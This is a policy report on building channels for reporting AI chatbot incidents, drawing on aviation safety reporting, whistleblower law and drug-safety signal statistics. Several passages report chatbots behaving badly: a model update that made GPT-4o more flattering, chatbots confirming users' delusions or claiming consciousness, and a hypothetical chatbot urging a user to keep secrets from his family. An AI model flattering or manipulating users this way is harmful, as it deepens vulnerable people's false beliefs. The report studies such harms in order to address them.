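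At its release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with software flaws that affect several of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that the center's experts will review reports and contact the affected companies where necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI's design, but that does not mean they have agreed to receive its reports.

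FLARE-AI does not format reports for the EU AI Office either. The Amsterdam user could download the file and attach it to a complaint, but would still have to fill in the Commission's form.

There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found, and the developers fixed unclear terms and missing options that the researchers pointed out. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system produces more reports, speeds up sorting or improves coordination. It is also hard to tell from a test with security researchers how someone just out of hospital would cope with the form.

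### What a useful report contains

For a chatbot, seven items do most of the work.

| Item | What the recipient can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Model or product name | Identify the company and the team responsible |
| Version and mode, such as extended reasoning | Test the same configuration and check whether an update caused or fixed the problem |
| Access route: website, app, programming interface or another company's product | Find out which instructions and safeguards applied, and whether a second company was involved |
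| Date and time | Find the logs and compare the event with the dates of updates |
| Conversation | See what the user wrote before the answer, and try to reproduce it |
| Effect | Judge how urgent the case is and which legal category might fit |
| Country | Determine which laws apply and which authority is responsible |

Users often cannot know the exact version of a model, because companies may change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. A precise date can make up for this, since the company knows which version it was running at the time. People forget dates, however, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) mentions the option of letting reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown.

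When these details are missing, it is harder to tell whether a change to a model caused harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through a web form. Only 86 gave the month in which the harm began. Many of those dates fell between April and September 2025, soon after the introduction of memory across chats and a GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering. The researchers could not tell whether the update was to blame, because chatbot use was also growing and the form for friends and relatives asked which platform the person had used but not which model.

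Even a complete transcript leaves out much of what an investigator needs. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users could see the answers but not their cause, which xAI traced to a change in the chatbot's hidden instructions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

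A link or identifier for the conversation is especially useful because it lets the company find the matching logs. Several developers asked for a way to generate such links automatically.

The European Commission requires much less information in its public complaints tool: the complainant's identity, the country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. It encourages people to add other details, but does not require the product version, the access route or the conversation. The Amsterdam user could therefore write two good paragraphs about manipulation but leave out the date, which would make the complaint much harder to investigate.

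The templates the Commission drafted for companies would not fill this gap. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the templates include fields for an EU database number, a serial or batch number and a firmware version, which suit a medical device better than a chatbot.

In FLARE-AI's consultation, people who receive reports wanted more detail, while those who file them wanted fewer questions. As a compromise, the system has a short required part followed by optional questions, which tired or upset people will probably skip. Because the AI Office requires contact details, it could instead take a short first report, with optional fields for the product, date and conversation link, and send further questions only to people whose cases look promising.

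### The privacy of conversation logs

The chatbot conversation is usually both the best evidence in a report and the most private part. People discuss illnesses, marriages and colleagues with chatbots, so a log may contain as much about other people as about the user.

Someone who sends a log to the AI Office may lose control over who sees it and how long it is kept. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the privacy statement for the downstream channel covers screenshots and correspondence. The Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes a file, then transfers the file to the EU's historical archives. It may also give data to outside experts, and the company under investigation can see the file. Complainants should leave out personal data about third parties unless it is strictly necessary.

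A reporter who blacks out names may still reveal sensitive information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered such information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. Heavy redaction also makes a report harder to check, as Gizmodo found with the FTC complaints. FLARE-AI is designed to scan free text for personal details with software, and to share less information with incident databases than with developers. The Human Line Project removed identifying details before giving its reports to researchers, who kept the written accounts private.

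Sending only the relevant exchange would expose less, but it could hide how the problem developed. Morrin and colleagues suspect that some risks build up over long use. In the 64 accounts where they could determine the length of use, people had used the chatbot for a median of 12 months.

A reasonable compromise would be to send the exchange, a few messages from before it and a conversation identifier, and to keep the rest in case the AI Office asks for it. The identifier reveals little to the company, which normally has the conversation already. The identifier is less useful to the AI Office, which would have to get the log from the company before the company deleted it.

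### Overload, and reports written by AI

In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence PBC, says that systems like FLARE-AI may face a flood of reports, many of them minor. The software project curl has already been flooded twice, first with bad reports and then with good ones.

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion. He is one of its lead developers, and in 2019 the project began to pay people who reported security flaws. It paid out over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, which seems good value. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, some of which took a long time to disprove. The project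 stopped paying at the end of January 2026.

By April the false reports had almost disappeared. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI, but 15% to 16% described real security flaws (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

Stenberg thinks money was a large part of the cause, but he also reports that other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node, saw no comparable rise. Ending the rewards probably helped, but it can't explain all of the improvement, because AI tools were getting better during the same months and curl changed its reporting platform twice. The AI Office offers no reward for a complaint, though competitors and campaigners could have other reasons to send many.

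The volume of good reports then became a problem. curl was soon receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg spent almost all his working time on them. The team needed more people. A better filter would not have helped much, because the reports deserved attention.

Many reports were also accurate about the fault but wrong about its importance. In one batch of 45 AI-generated findings, Stenberg judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and five to be security flaws. Staff at the AI Office should likewise give little weight to a reporter's severity rating. Stenberg explains that the project later began handling less serious flaws on a public site, where outsiders can help assess them. The AI Office could not make private conversations public in this way.

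The AI Office would have more trouble verifying reports than curl's developers, who can check a claim against the program's code. A forged chatbot conversation looks just like a real one, and a real answer may not appear again when someone repeats the question. To confirm a report, the AI Office would often need the company's logs.

Closing the channel to the public would avoid this work, but it could leave many incidents unreported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

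### Reports from people whom a chatbot has misled

Some people will honestly report plainly untrue claims because a chatbot has convinced them. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of 185 cases from the Human Line Project. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. In about half of the 102 cases, the chatbot reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs.

Nobody verified these accounts, and they came from people who had chosen to report harm, so they cannot show how common such cases are or whether the chatbots caused them. The head of the Human Line Project also co-wrote the study. Still, the accounts are a useful guide to what a public channel might receive. The researchers discarded 52 of the original 237 responses as empty, duplicated, too vague or otherwise unsuitable, a far smaller share than was discarded in the search of posts on X.

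Suppose a man writes to the AI Office that ChatGPT has become conscious and that OpenAI is holding it prisoner. A busy official would probably close the file. But if the man attaches a conversation in which ChatGPT tells him this and urges him not to tell his family, the report contains good evidence of a dangerous flaw. The official should assess what the chatbot wrote, not whether the man's conclusion is true.

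Officials should not try to diagnose him either. Clinicians with relevant training read the Human Line Project's accounts in pairs and initially disagreed about delusions in 29% of cases.

Friends and relatives may notice problems that the user cannot. Accounts from other people mentioned a loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, 38 percentage points more often than first-hand accounts did. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in an acute episode may be less able to recognise or report it, but relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. All four accounts of suicide necessarily came from others. The AI Office's public tool is open to anyone, so friends and relatives can use it, although they may not have access to the conversation.

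### Possible remedies and what they cost honest reporters

Most ways of keeping out bad reports also keep out some good ones.

| Remedy | Effect on bad reports | Cost to honest reporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named accounts, with a limit on reports | Makes it possible to block people who abuse the system, though they may open new accounts | Deters people who need anonymity; obstructs a group with many test results |
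| A small fee | Discourages mass submissions | Excludes people who cannot or will not pay |
| A declaration of AI use | Very little, because people can lie | Invites suspicion of those who tell the truth |
| A ban on AI-written reports | Removes some invented reports | Excludes people who need AI to write or translate |
| A required conversation link | Makes forgery harder | Excludes people who have deleted the conversation or are reporting for someone else |
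| Merging similar reports | Saves staff from reading the same case repeatedly | May hide a case that differs in an important detail |
| Publishing rejected reports | Embarrasses careless reporters | Exposes private conversations |

curl tried asking people to declare their use of AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments would create more work and because it could put off people who had found real flaws. The project does publish its rejected reports, which is reasonable for claims about software but would be a serious breach of privacy for most chatbot conversations.

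An AI-written report with a working link to the conversation is more useful than one written by a person without evidence. The AI Office would therefore do better to ask for the link, or an explanation if there is none, than to try to detect AI writing. It could use software to group similar reports and have a person decide whether to reject one. According to PPC Land, the privacy statement for the downstream channel already rules out using personal data for automated decisions.

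Staff could then sort reports first by danger, then by which authority or company is responsible, and finally by the strength of the evidence. A message about someone who is still following a chatbot's medical advice would then not wait behind a hundred about lost files. The number of reports about a problem is a poor guide to its urgency. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) found that the time and effort people spent on an incident was more strongly associated with reporting than the money they lost. If chatbot users behave similarly, a fault that wastes many people's time could lead to far more reports than one that puts a few people in hospital.

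## Protecting people who report, and what aviation shows

The AI Office's public complaints tool requires a name, and the best evidence for a complaint is often a private conversation. People may reasonably want to know what they risk by submitting their name and that conversation. Aviation authorities have dealt with a related worry since the 1970s, because the dangerous mistakes that pilots and mechanics know about are often their own.

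### Just culture in European aviation

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, ground crew and some other professionals to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, normally to their employer, which then has up to 72 hours to inform the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency.

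The regulation covers events that could endanger an aircraft or a person if nobody corrected the problem, so near misses count. Employers, national authorities and the EU agency must also run voluntary reporting systems for other hazards and for people who have no duty to report.

The regulation protects reporters through "just culture". Front-line staff do not face punishment for honest mistakes in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. For example, a mechanic who misreads a label and fits the wrong part would normally be protected, but one who signs off a repair that nobody carried out would not.

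In practice, this has several consequences:

- An employer may not penalise staff because of what a report says.
- Nobody may use the report against the reporter in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- A national authority may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it learned of only from the report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise.
- National databases of reports may not contain names or addresses.

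The first three protections also cover colleagues mentioned in the report, which makes it easier to report a mistake that several people made. They do not prevent an injured passenger from suing for damages.

A European Commission review found that the regulation had increased the number of reports, but that just culture had been hard to put into practice. That is not surprising, since somebody has to decide afterwards whether a mistake was honest or grossly negligent.

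### A host that cannot punish

The United States first tried a reporting system run by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It opened in May 1975 and received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the FAA that the regulator could not be the one to receive reports. The space agency NASA, which has no power to fine pilots or suspend their licences, took over as host in 1976.

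The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the limited immunity that the FAA offers people who use it. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions are met:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
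- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. Some pilots probably file reports mainly to protect themselves from a penalty, but NASA still gets the information.

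### From a pilot's report to a corrected chart

One of NASA's alerts in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the circuit that an aircraft flies while it waits, at a radio beacon called Gipper. Suppose a pilot notices that the controller expects a turn in one direction while the chart in the cockpit shows the other. The report would go through these steps:

1. The pilot fills in the form online or on paper. The name and contact details go on a separate strip at the top.
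2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to handle it.
3. If they see a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can correct it.
4. An analyst may telephone the pilot, for instance to ask which chart was in use.
5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and deletes its own record of the pilot's identity.
6. If the analysts selected the report for detailed study, they add a version without names to a public database. NASA destroys the original.

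In the Gipper case, an FAA office replied that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions. The office expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. NASA could not have ordered the correction, because it relies on other organisations to act.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. It also uses the reports for research and for a monthly newsletter where pilots can read about other people's mistakes.

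### Why most American railways stayed out

The US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, copied the system in 2007, and NASA again receives the reports and removes the names. But GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), an audit for the US Congress, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railways were taking part in August 2022. Those 23 employed about 23% of the eligible workers, and none was among the largest freight railways.

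The main difference is that a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, while a railway worker can use the railway reporting system only if the employer has signed an agreement with the regulator, and with the union if there is one. The FAA could promise not to use its own penalties, but railway workers also need protection from punishment by their employers, which is partly why the voluntary system depends on the employers' consent.

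GAO asked 14 railways outside the system why they had not joined or had left. Many gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Railways, out of 14 |
| --- | --- |
| They had their own reporting systems | 10 |
| They had concerns about the limits on disciplining staff | 6 |
| Reports would arrive too slowly | 5 |
| They doubted that reports would stay confidential | 5 |

Some of the delay that people complain about is there to protect the reporter. NASA waits at least 30 days before it sends a railway a report, so that managers cannot easily work out who wrote it, but it warns the railway sooner if the danger is urgent. On a very small railway, even a long delay may not hide the reporter.

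The largest freight railways promised to join in 2023, after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio. Two of them started partial trials, but negotiations over full membership stalled, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, last updated in August 2026, has 21 entries. Norfolk Southern is the only one of the largest freight railways listed, and it has only a pilot programme. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would require all of the largest freight railways to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

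The system seems to have helped the railways that used it. CBS News cites the regulator's finding that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways and by 3% at the others. Railways that volunteer may already care more about safety, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the system. Still, the railway copy's main failure was not enrolling enough companies.

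A railway that joins does not immediately win its workers' trust either. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial at one large freight railway. Workers doubted that the system would keep their names confidential and protect them from discipline, and their reports often lacked detail. They had some reason for doubt, because the trial was due to last only a year and the railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year.

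A channel for AI incidents should therefore not depend on each company agreeing to take part. The AI Office's tools already meet this condition, but FLARE-AI can deliver reports only to organisations that have agreed to receive them.

### What carries over to chatbot users

Immunity from penalties would give little protection to most chatbot users, who have broken no law and hold no licence that an authority could suspend. They are more likely to worry that strangers will read their conversations, that the company will close their account, or that nobody will respond to their report.

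Removing names protects a pilot who reports a problem better than it protects a chatbot user. A pilot's report about a misleading chart need not contain anything private, but a long chatbot conversation may identify the user even without a name. The company that runs the chatbot can also search its logs for text quoted in the report and find the user's account.

The AI Office could make it harder for OpenAI to identify the Amsterdam user by asking for every conversation in a given month in which ChatGPT claimed to have called a doctor, rather than for that user's log. OpenAI would then not know which user had complained, unless there was only one such conversation. This would take more work and would expose other users' conversations to officials.

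Article 85 of the AI Act does not prohibit a company from closing a user's account in retaliation for a report. This is probably rare because it would make the company look very bad, but losing an account could be serious for someone who relies on it for work or has years of saved conversations.

The European aviation rule would be fairly easy to adapt here by forbidding providers to restrict a user's account because of a report or its contents. As in aviation, the rule would need an exception for deliberate misuse. Otherwise, someone planning a fraud could protect their account by reporting one of the chatbot's answers. The rule would be harder to apply to people who provoke bad answers to test a chatbot, since they may break the company's terms for a good reason.

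Aviation rules also do more to address the fear of being ignored. The European Union requires aviation employers to tell staff regularly how they have acted on reports, because feedback encourages people to report. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, complainants will receive a reference number. This confirms that the complaint arrived, but hearing that OpenAI had corrected the false promises would mean more to the Amsterdam user.

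A neutral host like NASA would matter more to AI companies' staff than to users. Most users who complain presumably want action against the company, so it makes sense for them to write to an authority that can take it. An engineer who wants to discuss a near miss may hesitate to tell an office that can fine their employer, much as pilots hesitated to report to the FAA.

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems in other industries pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of penalties discourages the reports that people could learn from. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. For AI, a body without enforcement powers could receive engineers' reports of near misses, while the AI Office continued to handle complaints.

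### What the Whistleblower Directive covers

Insiders at AI companies have had stronger legal protection since 2 August 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation at work, began to cover reports of AI Act breaches. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave the date in advance, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it.

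The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool eight months earlier. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that its first users risked retaliation without this protection. An employee in Europe who reported the German wiki incident in June 2026 would have had to rely on anonymity or whatever protection national law offered.

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work.

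| Person | Protected by the Directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Employee, former employee or job applicant | Yes |
| Self-employed contractor, or someone working for a contractor or supplier | Yes |
| Shareholder, director, volunteer or trainee | Yes |
| Colleague or relative who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report | Yes |
| Worker whose contract falls outside EU law | Probably not |
| Chatbot user with no work connection to the company | No |
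| NGO or independent researcher with no work connection to the company | No |

The Directive prohibits retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. If an employer punishes someone after a report, it must prove that it had another reason. Reporters must have had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true, but they do not have to be right.

The Directive gives people who report their own mistakes less protection than aviation's just culture rules do. Suppose an AI engineer accidentally switches off a safeguard and notices before anyone is hurt. An aircraft mechanic who made a similar mistake could report the near miss, and the employer could not punish them for an honest mistake. The Directive protects the engineer only if the report concerns a breach of the law, and the engineer may not know whether there was one.

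This gap could be easy to miss because the whistleblower tool also accepts reports that do not identify a breach. An engineer may therefore be able to send a report that the Directive does not protect, and would then have to rely mainly on anonymity.

### What happens to a named complaint

According to PPC Land, the AI Office requires complainants' names so that it can check whether they have the right to complain. That is a good reason in the downstream channel, where a company must show that it builds on the model, but a much weaker one in the public tool, because Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain.

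The handling of these complaints differs sharply from NASA's practice. PPC Land describes how the downstream channel handles them, based on the Commission's privacy statement.

| Question | Aviation Safety Reporting System | AI Office's downstream channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may learn the reporter's identity? | NASA's staff | The AI Office, other Commission departments and, where necessary, national authorities and other EU bodies |
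| What can the organisation concerned see? | An alert without names | The case file, when it exercises its right to defend itself |
| How long does the recipient keep personal data? | Until it has processed the report | Ten years after it closes the file, before the file goes to the historical archives |

If a start-up complained in December 2026 and the case ended in 2029, the Commission would keep the personal data until 2039.

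The public tool has its own privacy page, whose rules may differ from those in the downstream statement, so the Amsterdam user should read it before attaching a conversation. The two already differ on referrals to other authorities, which need the complainant's consent in the public tool but only have to be legally permissible under the statement.

If the European Commission wants to fine a company, it is hard to avoid giving that company access to the file, because the company must be able to answer the evidence. The Commission could black out the complainant's name, but a conversation submitted as evidence might still identify them. The Commission's promise to treat downstream complaints confidentially therefore does not guarantee that the accused company will never learn who complained.

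Keeping personal data for ten years is easier to justify when a case ends in a fine, which the company may spend years challenging in court, than when the Commission rejects a complaint in the first week.

### Anonymity and follow-up questions

Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity.

| Type | Who knows the reporter's identity | Follow-up questions |
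| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Anyone who sees the report, including the company | Easy |
| Confidential | The recipient, which keeps it from others | Possible while the recipient has contact details |
| Anonymous | Nobody but the reporter | Possible only through a channel that hides who is answering |

The ASRS is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows the pilot's name for a time. The AI Office's whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports. The Office's complaints tools fall between open and confidential, since a complaint is not public but the accused company may see it.

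A recipient that has no way to ask questions can lose a lot of information. Over one year, 73% of the railway reports needed a call back to clarify something, but NASA succeeded in only 60% of those cases, so about three in ten reports went forward without the missing information. One passenger railway received a report that said only "I was speeding." Railway workers leave out details even though their forms are designed for their jobs, so chatbot users would probably leave out at least as much.

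The whistleblower tool's secure inbox avoids much of this problem, provided that the reporter comes back to read the questions, which someone who is ill or upset may not do. The AI Office can use the inbox to ask for a missing date without knowing the reporter's name. The website for the public complaints tool already has a secure inbox too, so the requirement for a name is not mainly technical.

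The AI Office could let members of the public report confidentially or anonymously. For confidential reports, it could keep names separate from conversations, as NASA does with the identification strip on its reporting form, so that the officials who first assess a complaint do not see who sent it. It could ask an anonymous reporter for their name later if the case needed a witness.

Anonymous reports would be harder to check and easier to send in bulk. The AI Office could act on one that included a link to the conversation, but OpenAI could use the same link to find the user's account. Users who want the AI Office to verify what a chatbot wrote will therefore often have to risk the company identifying them. A ban on retaliation would help them more than leaving their name off the form.

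## Finding patterns in many reports, and what drug safety shows

A single report of a chatbot telling someone to stop taking their medication may reflect an isolated error. Thirty such reports about one model could mean that it has a dangerous flaw, or only that it has many users. Medicines regulators face the same question when several patients report the same symptom after taking the same drug. Through pharmacovigilance, they monitor medicines after they go on sale, when far more people take them than in any trial and rare reactions begin to appear.

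### From a patient's report to a new warning

Patients in the EU can report a suspected side effect to their country's medicines authority without going through a doctor or the manufacturer. They do not have to show that the medicine caused the symptom. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires EU countries to encourage these reports, to offer ways of sending them besides a web form, and to record every one. Directive 2010/84/EU introduced the present wording in December 2010, according to *Title IX Pharmacovigilance* (2020).

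Manufacturers must also record every suspected reaction that patients or doctors tell them about. Manufacturers and authorities must send serious cases to EudraVigilance, the EU's central database, within 15 days, and non-serious cases from the EU within 90 days. A manufacturer therefore gains little by deciding that a reaction was mild, whereas a model provider that decides a user's message describes a mild incident need not tell the AI Office.

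By the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). A case can have several reports because follow-ups count separately. Patients in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) sent 113,300 reports in 2025, 11% fewer than in 2024. The agency puts their share at about 6% of reports from all countries. Among reports from within the area, it was nearly 18%.

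Nobody could read all of these reports closely, so software regularly summarizes them for each active substance, and specialists investigate the combinations of drug and symptom that stand out.

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reports about medicines on the market | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries, covering 2,799 substances | 14,555 |
| Potential signals that the European Medicines Agency reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
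| Signals that the agency passed to the EU's drug safety committee | 33 |
| Signals that national authorities passed to the committee | 27 |
| Committee assessments that led to new product information | 26 |

The agency closed 894 of its 1,201 potential signals without taking them further. Most potential signals came from screening EudraVigilance, and 27% came from the scientific literature. One of the 26 changes in product information concerned the cancer drug afatinib, which can make eyelashes grow. A far more serious signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led the European Commission to start a formal review.

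A trial scheme required manufacturers to search EudraVigilance for signals about selected substances. Between February 2018 and December 2025 they sent 61 separate notifications, and only one became a confirmed signal. Manufacturers could also raise concerns in their periodic safety reports, so these figures don't capture their whole contribution, but the result gives little reason to leave the search for patterns to the company that makes the product.

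### Two ratios that show what stands out

A widely used drug attracts many reports of every kind, so a high count of headache reports is weak evidence that the drug causes headaches. Regulators instead check whether headaches make up a much larger share of the reports on that drug than of the reports on all other drugs. If they do, the combination is worth investigating.

The comparison needs only four numbers.

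| | Reports of the harm in question | Reports of anything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product in question | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The **proportional reporting ratio** divides the harm's share of reports on the product by its share of reports on the others:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The **reporting odds ratio** compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

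Here is an invented example. Suppose the AI Office has 10,000 reports about chatbots, of which 1,000 concern model A.

| | Advice to stop medication | Anything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

Such advice makes up 3% of the reports on model A and 0.67% of those on other models, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4.5. The reporting odds ratio is (30 × 8,940) ÷ (970 × 60), or about 4.6. The two ratios are close because the advice is rare in both rows.

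With only thirty reports, some of the difference could be luck. To allow for this, analysts take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio (1.53 here) and calculate its standard error, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which is 0.226. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 7.2 for the odds ratio, so luck alone would be a poor explanation for model A's result.

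*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by members of the Italian chapter of the International Society of Pharmacovigilance, lists the usual tests for a statistical signal. One common test requires at least three reports and an interval that lies wholly above 1. Another requires three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value, which measures departure from chance, of at least 4. Model A passes both, with a chi-squared value of about 52.

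According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of ratio. A very low threshold produces more signals than staff can investigate, while a high one delays the discovery of real harms. The agency prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a reaction can be real even if it raises the risk only slightly.

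There is fairly good evidence that this kind of screening helps. The European Medicines Agency applied the proportional reporting ratio retrospectively to EudraVigilance data on 191 products, to see whether it would have revealed harms sooner than regulators had found them. PharmTech reports that it would have done so in about 54% of the cases with a clinically important reaction. In nearly half, screening would not have revealed the harm any sooner, so regulators still need trials, published case reports and doctors who notice something odd.

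### What patients add, and what nobody reports

The United Kingdom's Yellow Card scheme is a good test of whether reports from the public are worth collecting. It accepted reports only from health professionals between 1964 and October 2005, when it opened to patients. Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, compared all the reports from the next two years.

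| | Patients | Health professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 5,180 | 20,949 |
| Reports with at least one reaction that the regulator classed as serious | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Reports of a reaction that led to a hospital stay | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Median length of the description | 45 words | 15 words |
| Median time from reaction to report | 104 days | 28 days |
| Drug and reaction pairs that passed the statistical test | 649 | 1,939 |

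Patients reported drug reactions that doctors had not. Only 10.6% of the pairs of drug and reaction appeared in both groups' reports. Patients also wrote much more often than doctors about the effect on their lives, including panic, mood swings and suicidal thoughts.

Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced 508 new statistical signals, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared. A signal can disappear because patients' reports change the background against which each drug is compared. If patients report insomnia with many medicines, a drug that stood out for insomnia in doctors' reports may no longer do so. The combined data contained 47 signals for serious reactions that the official product information did not list, while eight such signals from the professionals' data were lost. The gains seem to outweigh the losses, although Avery and colleagues did not establish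 how many of the new signals were real harms. An authority could also avoid the losses by analysing the two groups' reports separately.

AI has no real counterpart to the doctor, who sees many patients and can recognise an unusual reaction. Researchers and downstream providers come closest, but they rarely see users' private conversations. Users' reports therefore matter more for chatbots than patients' reports do for medicines. But if chatbot users also waited 104 days to report a problem, the company might have deleted the logs by then.

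Most harms from medicines are never reported to a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies from 12 countries that compared known reactions with official reports. The median share that went unreported was 94%. Even severe reactions can go largely unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national programme had received reports of 4% of the 674 episodes over six years.

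Many people don't know they can report side effects. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, only 8.5% had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. Of those who had experienced a side effect, 85% said they had told a health professional, but fewer than 1% had used the scheme (Avery, in *Evaluation of patient reporting to the Yellow Card System*). Almost half of the patients who did report had learned about the scheme at a pharmacy; for chatbot users, the closest equivalent place to learn about reporting is the chatbot itself.

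Missing reports do not necessarily distort the ratios. If only one in twenty people reports a problem, whatever the model or harm, all four numbers shrink in the same proportion and the ratios stay the same. The reporting odds ratio does not change even if model A's users report everything twice as often, or if users of all models report medical advice twice as often as other problems. It is misleading when people become more likely to report one particular harm from one particular model, as they do after news stories about it.

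### What a news story does to the numbers

Suppose a newspaper writes that model A told a man to stop taking his heart medication. Over the next month, 60 more users remember similar advice from model A and report it. Their reports may all be true, and the model has not changed, but the proportional reporting ratio rises from 4.5 to 12.7.

| What happens, with reports on other models unchanged | Reports of the advice from model A | All reports on model A | PRR | ROR |
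| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the story | 30 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| The story prompts 60 more reports of such advice | 90 | 1,060 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| The story doubles reports of every kind about model A | 60 | 2,000 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| A price rise, and no story, prompts 2,000 complaints about model A | 30 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, many complaints about money obscure the same 30 reports about medication. The 95% interval for the odds ratio now runs from 0.97 to 2.3, so model A no longer meets the test for a signal. A channel that mixes billing complaints with reports of danger could easily miss a real signal, so staff should remove such complaints before calculating anything.

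Something like the newspaper example seems to have happened with semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* examined reports in the US drug safety database. Panic attacks appeared in 6.7 of every 10,000 reports on semaglutide from 2018 to 2022, and in 42 of every 10,000 in 2023 and 2024, after a European safety review had drawn public attention to the drug. Reports on dulaglutide, a similar drug, rose much less. Before July 2023, semaglutide showed no statistically significant excess over either comparison drug. The timing suggests that publicity produced most of the increase, but the database does not record how many people took each drug, so it cannot prove this.

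The AI Office could make the same check by calculating the ratio only from reports that arrived before the newspaper story, to see whether model A already stood out. The date of the conversation would be less useful, because the story would also prompt people to report old conversations. In the invented example, the ratio was 4.5 before the story appeared, so the AI Office would be right to investigate.

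### Why a ratio is not a rate of harm

A ratio of 4.5 does not mean that model A is 4.5 times as dangerous as the others. Suppose model A has 50 million users and the other models together have another 50 million. Model A's users then sent 0.6 reports of the advice per million users, half the rate of 1.2 per million for the other models. The advice stands out among the reports on model A only because that model's users reported so few other problems.

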